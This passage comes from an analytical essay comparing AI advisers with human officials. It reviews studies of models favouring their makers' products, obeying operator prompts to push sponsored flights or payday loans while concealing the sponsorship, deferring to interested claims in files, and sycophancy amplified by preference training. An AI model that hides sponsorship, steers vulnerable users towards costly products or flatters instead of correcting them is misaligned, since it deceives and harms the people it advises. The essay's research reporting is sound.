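Companies that make language models also sell other products, and could profit if their models recommended those products. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name, choose or recommend a brand in 42 categories, from running shoes to banks. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, named Claude in 92 per cent of their answers, compared with 15 per cent for models from other companies.

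Parikh's findings suggest that this preference is not commercial, although it looks that way. Companies' models did not favour their other products, and Google's models recommended Google's search engine and its Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did. A commercial agenda would surely have included products worth so much to Google. A likelier explanation is that developers teach a model its name and character during post-training, so the name comes up readily when somebody asks about assistants. Parikh's main figures on this point cover only Anthropic, and they don't show whether Claude was the right recommendation. He also disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 helped with the work and that several Claude models were among his subjects.

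Comparing models' rankings with test results gives a better measure of unjustified favour. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank competing AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics. On average, the models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than scores on standard tests would justify, which is equivalent to one place higher in every fifth ranking. OpenAI's models favoured their own company's products most. The tests leave out things a buyer may reasonably care about, such as price or ease of use, but that can't easily explain why all three companies' models ranked their own products too high.

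These are modest effects on narrow questions. Parikh's other findings suggest that one company's preferences could have a broader effect, on advice that has nothing to do with AI. In 26 of the 42 categories, the brand that models most often recommended differed from the one they most often named. For example, they named Nike but recommended Brooks, and named Chrome but recommended Firefox. Models from every major company made similar switches.

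Parikh looked for the source in three open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. The switch grew mainly during preference training, when the chance of picking the recommended brand over the famous one rose by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet the training data hardly mentioned brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers used for one family of models, the better-rated answer named the recommended brand only three times. The developers of another model, Tulu 3, had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the answers, and preference training moved Tulu's picks 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o favours (plausible range 2 to 14). Parikh suspects that models pick up such preferences from the models that rate their answers, though he tested this only on Tulu and with a newer version of GPT-4o than its developers had used.

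If he is right, a model can inherit a preference from another company's model without anyone intending it. Like the Canadian financial advisers' belief in expensive funds, such a preference would be harder to remove than a commission. It would also produce correlated errors, so a minister who consults models from three developers may be getting the preferences of a single judge three times.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that training can build the developer's interest into a commercial AI assistant. A human financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so her firm can try to keep one from affecting the other. An AI assistant, however, may learn from measures of how long users stay or how much they spend. The developer's interest is then part of the training target, and current methods struggle to separate the two. If they can't be separated, the company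 must stop the conflicted activity under the standard for a *fiduciary*, someone such as a trustee who has a legal duty to act in another person's interest.

The contrast with human advisers is probably smaller than this suggests, since the *Bribing the Self* experiments showed that a commission can change an adviser's view of the evidence before she gives any advice. But a regulator can ban commissions and check contracts for them, while an interest that enters through a training target is harder to find. If that interest is in keeping users satisfied, it also adds to the pressure to please, so some of the error a principal would count under *P* may exist because it serves the AI's maker.

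### Instructions to favour a sponsor

Many people reach a language model through a service, such as a travel site, that another company (the *operator*) runs. The operator writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins and that the user normally doesn't see. An operator with an agenda can write it into the system prompt in one sentence.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether AI models would favour a sponsor over a customer. They told 23 models to act as booking assistants and to give priority to certain airlines that paid the site a commission, but left them free to recommend others. A customer then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The average rate was 83 per cent for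 Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 for GPT-5.1, 37 for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers whose jobs suggested they were well off, on average 64 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for other customers. Reasoning widened this gap, mainly by raising the rate for better-off customers.

In a second experiment the customer asked to book a particular flight on an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative. GPT-5.1 did so in 81 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the customer and the reasoning setting. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, but averaged across models, 65 per cent of the replies that raised the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one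 the customer wanted, but it concealed the sponsorship in at least 95 per cent of the replies in which it raised the sponsored flight. The Chinese propaganda officials also slanted their reports mostly by omission.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten models that anyone can download and run, and on two from OpenAI. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 47 per cent of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53 per cent. Both teams used a language model to classify the replies, and Maier and colleagues showed that the figures depend heavily on which one is used. On the same 1,000 replies from the ten models, one classifier counted 47 per cent as recommending the sponsored flight, another 65 and a third 71. For hidden sponsorship the counts ranged from 5 to 34 per cent. All three classifiers found that the models often recommended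 the sponsored flight, so the behaviour is real, but a difference of 10 or 20 points between two studies may come only from how the replies were classified.

The replication also shows how this agenda differs from a human one. Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 how much commission the site earned and how much money the customer had. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from 500 to 200,000 dollars changed it by about 80. An underwriter paid by the contract has a reason to care how much each contract pays. GPT-3.5 had no such interest in the commission. It served the site's interest by following the instruction, and its recommendations also depended on whether the customer could afford the flight, but hardly at all on the size of the commission.

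Since the agenda is in the instructions, other instructions might remove it. Wu and colleagues tried changing the system prompt, telling models to act only in the customer's interest. This worked for many of them, though GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight, often in over 90 per cent of trials. Maier and colleagues tried the user's side instead, adding a sentence of at most about thirty words or word fragments to the customer's message:

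| What the customer added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Treat me as the client of an independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

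The last two requests unsurprisingly worked, since they tell the model which flight to choose. The request to disregard sponsorship is more informative because it leaves the choice open, and it worked nearly as well. A customer who knows that her adviser may have a sponsor can therefore remove most of the effect by asking it to disregard sponsorship. This takes far less effort than Bacon's remedies against self-serving counsellors, but she still has to suspect an agenda or ask for a table out of habit.

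The payday loan experiments are less reassuring. Payday lenders offer short-term loans at very high cost, often to people who can't borrow elsewhere. Wu and colleagues told models to promote such lenders when that was necessary for the user's benefit, and then had a user in serious financial difficulty ask for advice. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1 per cent of replies, while the other nine models did so in at least 60 per cent. In the replication by Maier and colleagues, the ten open models mentioned a lender or such a loan in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts came from a keyword search, which also catches warnings against the loans, though a check of 30 replies suggested that this added less than 2 per cent.

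Maier and colleagues did not test their added sentences on this case. They argue that people in financial distress cannot compare offers, so only the developer's safety training can protect them. Claude's result suggests that safety training can provide this protection, and that a model can follow a sponsor's instruction in one case and ignore it in a more harmful one.

Operators can also influence advice by assigning a role. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), telling a model to act as a sales representative raised the number of replies that proposed a concrete next step from two in five to all five. With only five scenarios, chance could explain that difference. In one scenario, a buyer looking for an office was unsure about the next six months. The general assistant explained the trade-off without making a clear choice, while the model in the sales role recommended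 a 24-month term and offered to lock it in.

These experiments use invented services and explicit instructions, so they show how models respond to such instructions but not how many operators give them. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, but it labels them, places them below the answer and says that it generates answers independently of them.

For the minister, the operator is whoever sets up the ministry's assistant. Suppose the procurement directorate manages the contract and adds an instruction to stress the value of continuing existing programmes. The procurement chief's agenda would then reach her through an assistant that appears to have none. It would also reach every other official who used the assistant, so she could no longer count on their disagreement to warn her.

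### Agendas in the files

A model with honest makers and a neutral system prompt can still give advice that serves somebody's interest, because it relies on documents written by people with a stake in the subject. It inherits the gaps in those documents and may also give their claims too much weight.

*Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) examines how models use company records of customers and deals to answer questions such as whether a potential customer is worth pursuing. The records contain optimistic claims by people with a stake in the answer. This differs from sycophancy because the model defers to the person who made the claim, not to the user. The claims also do not come from an outside attacker or contradict anything the model already knows. Models still deferred to these claims when given the surrounding records. An experienced sales manager discounts a colleague's enthusiasm because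 she knows how he is paid, but a record that states only the claim gives the model no such reason to discount it.

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating and description, the models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 trials. But they recommended an invented brand half the time if its rating was only 0.075 stars higher.

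Chu and Hou then kept the facts equal and changed only the wording of one invented brand's description. Pressure to buy quickly had little effect. Claims that sounded like evidence, such as a fictitious peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants, led the models to recommend the brand 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent without them. With these claims, the rate was 55 per cent for Claude Sonnet, 69 for GPT-4o-mini and 99 for Gemini 3 Flash. The claims had as much effect as a rating 0.17 stars higher. When they were more aggressive, Claude became suspicious, or at least less responsive, and its rate fell to 9 per cent.

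Product facts explained 82 per cent of the variation in the models' rankings, so the models did attend to evidence, but they couldn't tell it from a sentence written to resemble it. If the same is true of ministry files, a department that fills its papers with test statistics will do better with an AI adviser than one that makes an equally good case in plain words. Asking for a neutral comparison table, which worked against the airline sponsors, would not help here because the table would contain the department's figures.

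When all nine invented brands used the same language, it stopped working, and the well-known brand won 94 per cent of the time. Each invented brand still had to use it, because a brand that didn't while its rivals did received no recommendations. Departments that send reports to the same model could end up competing in the same way. The winner would probably be the option already most familiar to the model, which in defence procurement would often be the established supplier.

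People can also introduce an agenda by choosing to use a model at all, as when Albania's government presented Diella as an answer to corruption. An official who controls the question, the files and the choice of model has several ways to get the answer he wants, and the simplest is to keep asking. If a model recommends cancelling the vehicle in 20 per cent of sessions and continuing in the rest, an official who wants cancellation and runs ten sessions has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one answer he can forward to the minister. The minister would see a recommendation from a program with no stake in the decision and would have no reason to ask about the other nine sessions.

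The table sets the human distortions beside their nearest counterparts in AI advisers.

| Human distortion | Nearest AI counterpart | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turf | Recommending itself or its maker's assistant | Strong that assigned roles slant advice in many models, though this may be role-play. Moderate for favouring the maker's AI products, and no sign of it for the maker's other products. |
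| Factional loyalty | Following an operator's hidden instruction to favour a sponsor | Strong in simulations, which two teams ran on over 30 models. The size is uncertain, and nobody has measured it in government. |
| Career positioning | Overrating its own work or overstating its success | Moderate for preferring its own texts. Weak for false reports of success. |
| Blame avoidance | Hedging that protects the maker | Weak. The mechanism is plausible, but some evidence points the other way. |
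| Sincere beliefs that suit the adviser's firm | Preferences absorbed from the model that rated its answers | Moderate for consumer brands. Only one test traces them to a particular judge. |
| Selective or slanted reports from below | Repeating claims that interested parties wrote into its files | Strong for product descriptions. Untested on government documents. |

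## How strongly AI advisers are pushed to please

An instruction to favor a sponsor slants an AI adviser's answers only on the service whose operator wrote it. Pressure to please comes from training, so it can affect any answer a model gives on any service. In the comparison between officials and AI advisers, *P*(AI) is the error this pressure causes.

### How ratings turn into agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically how preference training can reward agreement. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training.) Once judges have compared pairs of answers, developers build a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score *r*, and fit it so that the scores reproduce the judges' choices:

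*chance that judges prefer answer 1 to answer 2* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Suppose a user writes that the armoured vehicle passed its trials, which is false. One answer accepts the claim and another corrects it. The judges choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, perhaps because it is more pleasant to read or because they don't know the facts. Its score is then about 0.2 higher than the correction's.

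Next, developers adjust the model to earn higher scores without straying too far from its original behaviour. The idealised version of this step multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* measures how hard the developers push for high scores, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The table shows what happens as they push harder on a model that originally accepted the false claim 30 times in 100.

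| Strength of the push (*β*) | How often the model accepts the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |

Judges who are almost evenly split can therefore produce a model that usually agrees. If they had preferred the correction by the same margin, the rate of agreement at a strength of 10 would have fallen to 5 per cent. Preference training increases whatever the judges favour, so it would increase frankness if they favoured that.

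The model's starting point matters too. A model that accepted the claim only once in 100 answers would reach 7 per cent at a strength of 10, so training does little harm where a model already almost always answers correctly. The example also gives every agreeable answer the same score. In practice scores vary, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeable answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. In their computer experiments, scores often favoured agreement, and the models' behaviour shifted in every set-up. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

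People who judge AI answers lean slightly towards those that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing records of people's choices between answers, they found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

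Later work suggests that people prefer validating answers only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers three collections of people's choices between answers, including ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Still, a preference as small as 55 per cent could become a habit if the push were strong enough.

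In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because it flattered users and praised poor ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked, an explanation that Shapira and colleagues cite as consistent with their account. User feedback is riskier to train on than ratings from hired judges, because a judge usually rates an answer to somebody else's message, while a user who clicks thumbs-up may be rewarding agreement with herself.

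### Subordinates judged by their superior's opinion

The economist Canice Prendergast described a similar mechanism among people in *A Theory of Yes Men* (1993). In his model, a superior can't check a subordinate's report against the truth, so she compares it with her own impression. The subordinate has some idea of what that impression is, and his pay depends on how closely his report matches it.

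Suppose an official calculates that the vehicle needs another 900 million, but has heard the minister mention 500 million. Nobody will know the true cost for years. If she judges him by how close his figure is to hers, he might report 600 million. The more he knows about her view, the less his report reflects his own evidence. She may then take his figure as independent support for hers, when it largely repeats her own opinion. A yes man hides what he knows, as does the engineer who copies a colleague to protect his reputation, but the yes man copies the person he is advising.

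Prendergast showed that a superior can't easily stop a subordinate from telling her what she wants to hear. If she stops rewarding agreement, he has less reason to distort his report, but also less reason to work hard at finding anything out. The argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how often subordinates distort their reports.

Judges in preference training often resemble Prendergast's superior, since they too may reward answers that match their beliefs when they can't check the facts. A subordinate learns the opinions of one superior, but a model learns from judgements on a great many conversations, so it may pick up a general habit of agreeing with whatever view the user expresses.

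The official also responds to rewards he can still gain or lose. By the time the minister consults a model, its developers have usually finished adjusting it, and nothing she does will reward it further. If she followed Machiavelli's advice and showed the model that the truth doesn't offend her, this would work only as an instruction, if at all, because the model has no fear of losing her favour.

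### Where in training the habit appears

Researchers can see when sycophancy increases by testing open models after each stage of training, as Parikh did with brands. Two teams tested for sycophancy this way and reached different conclusions.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested a version of the open model OLMo 3 on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in their study could answer correctly. They then challenged each answer with messages ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model acknowledge its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent afterwards.

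This looks like the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, but agreement was not favoured in the training data. The preferred answers agreed with the user 5.9 per cent of the time and the rejected ones 6.4 per cent. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false claim, that answer was preferred in just 10.6 per cent of cases. Blank and colleagues found no examples of an assistant abandoning a correct answer under pressure.

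Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that had written the answers. For about half the data, OLMo's developers had taken every preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, so that OLMo would learn from the difference in quality. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to a challenge, and OLMo seems to have learned that too. When the researchers trained a copy with the labels reversed, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

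Across 15 pairs of models from three families, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. No small set of bad examples was responsible, since removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 training pairs, chosen as the most likely causes, did not reduce sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a similar attempt on the same data, in which removing 30,000 pairs helped only slightly.

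Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave three open models three tests of sycophancy. The tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with an opinion the user had stated, and how far it validated users who described personal problems. The table shows each model's score just before and just after preference training. A higher score means more sycophancy.

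| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with stated opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates users on personal matters | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and most of the sycophancy was present before that stage. On personal matters, the largest increase generally came during *instruction tuning*, the earlier stage in which a model learns from example conversations. OLMo's largest increase on stated opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

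Two differences in method may explain why Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect in OLMo 3 than Yang and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful objections, the last backed by citations, and the model gave in to these 60 per cent of the time even before preference training, which left less room for an increase. Yang and colleagues also combined results from mathematics and medicine questions, while Blank and colleagues used short multiple-choice questions. The teams agree more closely on Tülu 3, which gave up correct answers slightly less often after preference training in both studies.

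Yang and colleagues' result does not rule out human and AI judges as a cause either. As they acknowledge, commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the example text used in instruction tuning. An open model could therefore have learned the habit from that text. Both studies used small models of 3 to 8 billion adjustable parameters, so the causes may differ in the larger models that ministers are likely to consult.

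The usual explanation, that judges like agreement and models learn to agree, is therefore incomplete. If Blank and colleagues are right, a model can inherit sycophancy from other models, much as it may inherit their brand preferences, even if no judge preferred agreeable answers.

### Eleven models and a panel of strangers

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, approve of what users do. They used 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault. In all of these posts, the voters had blamed the person asking.

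Cheng and colleagues counted only the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action. Among these, the models approved in 51 per cent of the Reddit cases and 47 per cent of the statements about harmful acts.

The best-known result, repeated in newspapers, is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The paper's own figures suggest a gap of 49 percentage points, which is much larger than the literal meaning of 149 approvals from models for every 100 from people. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the 49 covers two sets of cases. In the advice cases, people approved 39 per cent of the time and the models' average was 48 higher. If that means percentage points, the models approved about 87 per cent of the time, over twice as often as people did. The other set was Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero because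 Cheng and colleagues had chosen posts that voters condemned. Nothing can be a given percentage more than zero, so the 49 makes sense only as a difference in percentage points.

That rate leaves out replies that took no explicit side. On the advice questions, the median model's rate came from only 885 replies to 3,027 questions. A model that often avoids giving an opinion but approves when it gives one would still score high.

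Cheng and colleagues' 2025 draft took its human answers from highly rated Reddit replies and professional columnists. These people had nothing to gain from the person asking and would not have to deal with that person later. Reddit users may also win approval from other readers by being harsh. The study therefore compares models with people who feel almost no pressure to please, and doesn't show that AI flatters more than an adviser who depends on the person being advised, such as a courtier.

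A principal would need to know how much more often officials approve of a minister's plans than strangers would before using the 49 points to estimate *P*(AI) − *P*(human). Nobody has measured this. If officials approve as often as the models do, the whole gap disappears. The rate also measures approval, which is not always an error, since an adviser may approve of a plan because it is good.

Cheng and colleagues studied the effect of such approval in three further experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot set either to approve or to disapprove.

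In the live conversations, people who talked to the approving chatbot came away feeling about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes, where participants also wrote a letter to the other person. About 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one.

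Participants rated the approving replies as better and were more inclined to use the same adviser again. They trusted replies more when they believed a person had written them, but approval swayed them about as much when they believed the writer was an AI.

Approval had a stronger effect on participants who considered their adviser objective. A minister who believes that a program has no stake in the answer may therefore examine its agreement less closely than an official's. Participants were poor at detecting the slant; according to Stanford's account, they rated the approving and disapproving models equally objective. However, Cheng and colleagues measured how objective each adviser seemed and did not assign it at random, so easily persuaded people may just have given higher ratings.

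The experiments compared an adviser that approved with one that disapproved. They had no group without an adviser, so they can't show whether consulting an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than deciding alone.

### Agreeable advice that moved people the other way

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included a group without an adviser. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a list of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, how to estimate a tax bill or whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. Most of the decisions affected participants' pay.

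Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they made their final choice right away, and for others they talked for a few minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 before choosing. Each conversation began with a message stating the participant's leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning, and it offered 63 per cent more supporting arguments than opposing ones. It was more flattering than critical on all 30 decisions.

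Even so, participants moved away from their leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices in standard deviations, which reflect how much people's choices normally vary. Without a chatbot, the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a conversation with the chatbot, the gap was 0.22 smaller, because each side had moved about 0.11 towards the other. The estimated gap was smaller for 25 of the 30 decisions. Only one decision, about how much to pay for coffee, showed a noticeable effect in the opposite direction, and the evidence for it was weak.

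Moving towards the middle isn't always an improvement, but on the decisions with a right answer, the chatbot made participants' answers more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think it gave enough useful information to outweigh the slant from its flattery. An adviser who gives a minister five reasons for her plan and three against may still help her if she had thought of only one of the reasons against.

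They also tested a chatbot that they had instructed to make participants feel confident in their leanings. It was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supporting argument than an opposing one. The extra flattery removed nearly all the benefit of the advice, though it did not make choices more extreme than those of people who decided alone. The gap between the two sides was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot, a difference that chance could easily produce.

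These results allow a rough estimate of how much flattery weakened the ordinary chatbot's effect. Doubling the slant from 29 to 59 points reduced the two sides' movement toward each other by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the effect is proportional, a chatbot with no slant would have moved them together by about 0.4 standard deviations instead of 0.22. Nobody tested such a chatbot, and removing the slant might have other effects that offset some of the gain. But the estimate shows how an adviser can be useful and still be much less useful than it could be because it tries to please.

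Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result. Most correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82 per cent expected it to push people further in the direction they already favoured. Only 2.4 per cent predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would move people closer together and that more flattery would work against this. The experts seem to have assumed that flattering words lead to worse decisions, and many studies that measure only words rely on the same assumption.

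This result is more compatible with Cheng and colleagues than it might seem. In both studies, people who talked to a more flattering chatbot stayed more attached to their own view than those who talked to a less flattering one. The findings differ because the two teams used different comparisons. An adviser that approves of everything is worse than one that disagrees when the user is wrong, but an ordinary chatbot can still be better than no adviser.

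The studies conflict on whether people want flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the approving chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like mild agreement but dislike excessive flattery, which would give developers a commercial reason to keep some flattery but not to keep increasing it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

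### People and a chatbot advise on the same donation

A principal choosing between a human and an AI adviser needs to know how the two compare under the same conditions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared them in a study of 572 people, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour*. Participants could win £97 in a lottery and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest decided alone.

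The chatbot approved of what the participant intended in 87 per cent of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47 per cent. The human figure is close to the 39 per cent that Cheng and colleagues found for advice questions, although the advisers here were talking to the person directly. The human advisers openly challenged the participant in 3 per cent of conversations, and the chatbot never did.

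When the researchers asked the chatbot to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But when it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £37, almost the same as the £36 that human advisers suggested. The human advisers came from the same group as the people they advised, so it isn't surprising that they had similar ideas of a reasonable donation. The chatbot seems to have arrived at a similar figure by accommodating the participant. A minister who mentions her plans when asking a model for a recommendation may therefore get a different answer than if she had left them out.

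Despite these differences, donations were similar. They averaged £26 among people who had talked to the chatbot, £28 among those who had talked to another person, and £30 among those who had decided alone. Chance could account for the gaps. Participants still rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. They also thought advisers who agreed with them, human or chatbot, were less manipulative.

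How much to give to charity is a matter of values with no correct answer, so the experiment can't show which adviser led to more mistakes. The human advisers also put in little effort, writing about 65 words per conversation compared with the chatbot's 525, and more than a third of the people they advised did not believe they were talking to a human. Like the Reddit voters, these advisers had no career that depended on the person they advised. However, the study removes one objection to Cheng and colleagues' comparison, that Reddit users are unusually argumentative, because the model also agreed much more often than ordinary strangers did in a private conversation.

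### Asking without revealing a view

Models react to the opinion a user expresses, so a principal may get better advice by not expressing one. *Ask Don't Tell*, a working paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a chatbot was less likely to be sycophantic if it first turned the user's statement into a question (cited in O'Brien, 2026, *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*). In the minister's case, "The vehicle is vital to the army, so we should continue" would become "Should the ministry continue with the vehicle?"

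Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told O'Brien that models are more sycophantic when users are more emphatic. When Blank and colleagues challenged models' correct answers, the models gave in more often if the objection was aggressive or named a specific wrong answer.

Rewording a statement as a question follows Bacon's advice to hide one's leaning. A model in a fresh session has only the text it is given, and the minister, or software that rewrites her messages, can remove her opinion from that text with almost no effort.

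Hiding the asker's view from a model won't always be so easy. If the minister has called the vehicle vital on television, a model that can search the web may find the interview, and the ministry's own files may record her view. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may also know what she thinks. Rewording a question also won't necessarily remove a false assumption from it. For example, "How can we finish the vehicle by next year?" assumes that the ministry should finish it.

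### Principals with power

Nobody in these experiments could promote or dismiss an adviser, and none had known the adviser for long. The longest conversations lasted eight rounds. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants used chatbots repeatedly over about an hour, but each conversation dealt with a separate problem. The effect was no weaker in their last five decisions than in their first five.

The power of the person asking should matter a good deal to human advisers. An official who disagrees with a minister risks his next posting, whereas a stranger on Reddit risks nothing, so *P*(human) is probably higher in a ministry than in any of these studies. If a model, which has no posting to lose, is equally likely to agree whoever is asking, the difference between the two advisers will be smaller for a minister than for the people in the experiments.

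But models do respond to signs of a user's status, as when they steered well-off customers towards the sponsored flight more often than other customers. A model might also defer more to somebody who introduces herself as the defence minister, either because people in its training text defer to ministers or because it treats her title as evidence that she knows the subject. A ministry could test this cheaply by giving a model the same file and the same mistaken opinion many times, attributing the opinion to the minister in half the sessions and to a junior clerk in the rest, and comparing how often the model corrects it in each case.

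The effect of a long relationship is harder to predict. A trusted official may become franker over the years because he has learned which disagreements the minister will forgive, or he may become more dependent on her. An AI assistant with a long memory accumulates more evidence of her views, which gives it more to agree with. To test whether it does become more agreeable, researchers would need months of a minister's private conversations with her assistant, which few ministers would share.

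## Weighing an adviser with an agenda against one that pleases

An adviser's agenda usually does harm even when the person being advised knows about it, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A minister who knows that her procurement chief always asks for too much money can allow for it, but he expects her to do so and chooses his words accordingly.

### What a known agenda costs

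Suppose the right sum to spend on the armoured vehicle next year lies between 0 and 1 billion, and the minister thinks every amount equally likely. The procurement chief knows the right sum. The minister wants to spend exactly that, and the chief wants her to spend *b* more. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the amount she spends and the amount they wanted, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. The chief can say anything he likes without penalty, and she can't check it.

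Let *b* be 0.05, or 50 million. If the minister believed the chief's figures, the chief would add 50 million to each. Knowing this, the minister would subtract 50 million. He would then add 100 million, and so on, until she could learn nothing from an exact figure.

Rough statements can survive, because a small exaggeration isn't worth a large jump. The chief can send at most *N* different messages, where *N* is the largest whole number for which

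2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

The left-hand side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so the adviser has three. He can in effect say that the right sum is below 133 million, between 133 and 467 million, or above 467 million. The minister then spends the middle of the range the adviser names, which is 67, 300 or 733 million.

The chief has no reason to lie about the range. If the right sum is exactly 133 million, he would like her to spend 183 million, which is 117 million away from both the 67 million she would spend on hearing the lowest message and the 300 million she would spend on hearing the middle one. If the right sum is any lower, he prefers the lowest message, and if it is a little higher, he prefers the middle one. Each range is also 200 million wider than the one below it, so his advice is most precise when he admits what he least wants to tell her, that the vehicle needs little.

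With this advice, the minister's expected loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she had no adviser and always spent 500 million. The table shows how quickly advice loses its value as the adviser's agenda grows. The typical error is the square root of the expected loss.

| Extra sum the chief wants | Messages he can send | Expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any exact figure | 0 | 0 |
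| 10 million | 7 | 0.003 | 57 million |
| 50 million | 3 | 0.016 | 126 million |
| 100 million | 2 | 0.031 | 176 million |
| 250 million | 1 | 0.083 | 289 million |

At 250 million, the chief would send the same message whatever the truth was, so the minister does no better than if she had never asked. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) note that on a single question, such talk is informative only if the expert's incentive to exaggerate is not too large. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* points out that if the chief gained exactly what the minister lost, he could never tell her anything useful. But advisers usually deal with several questions at once, and a chief who wants the same extra sum for every programme can still say honestly which one needs the money most.

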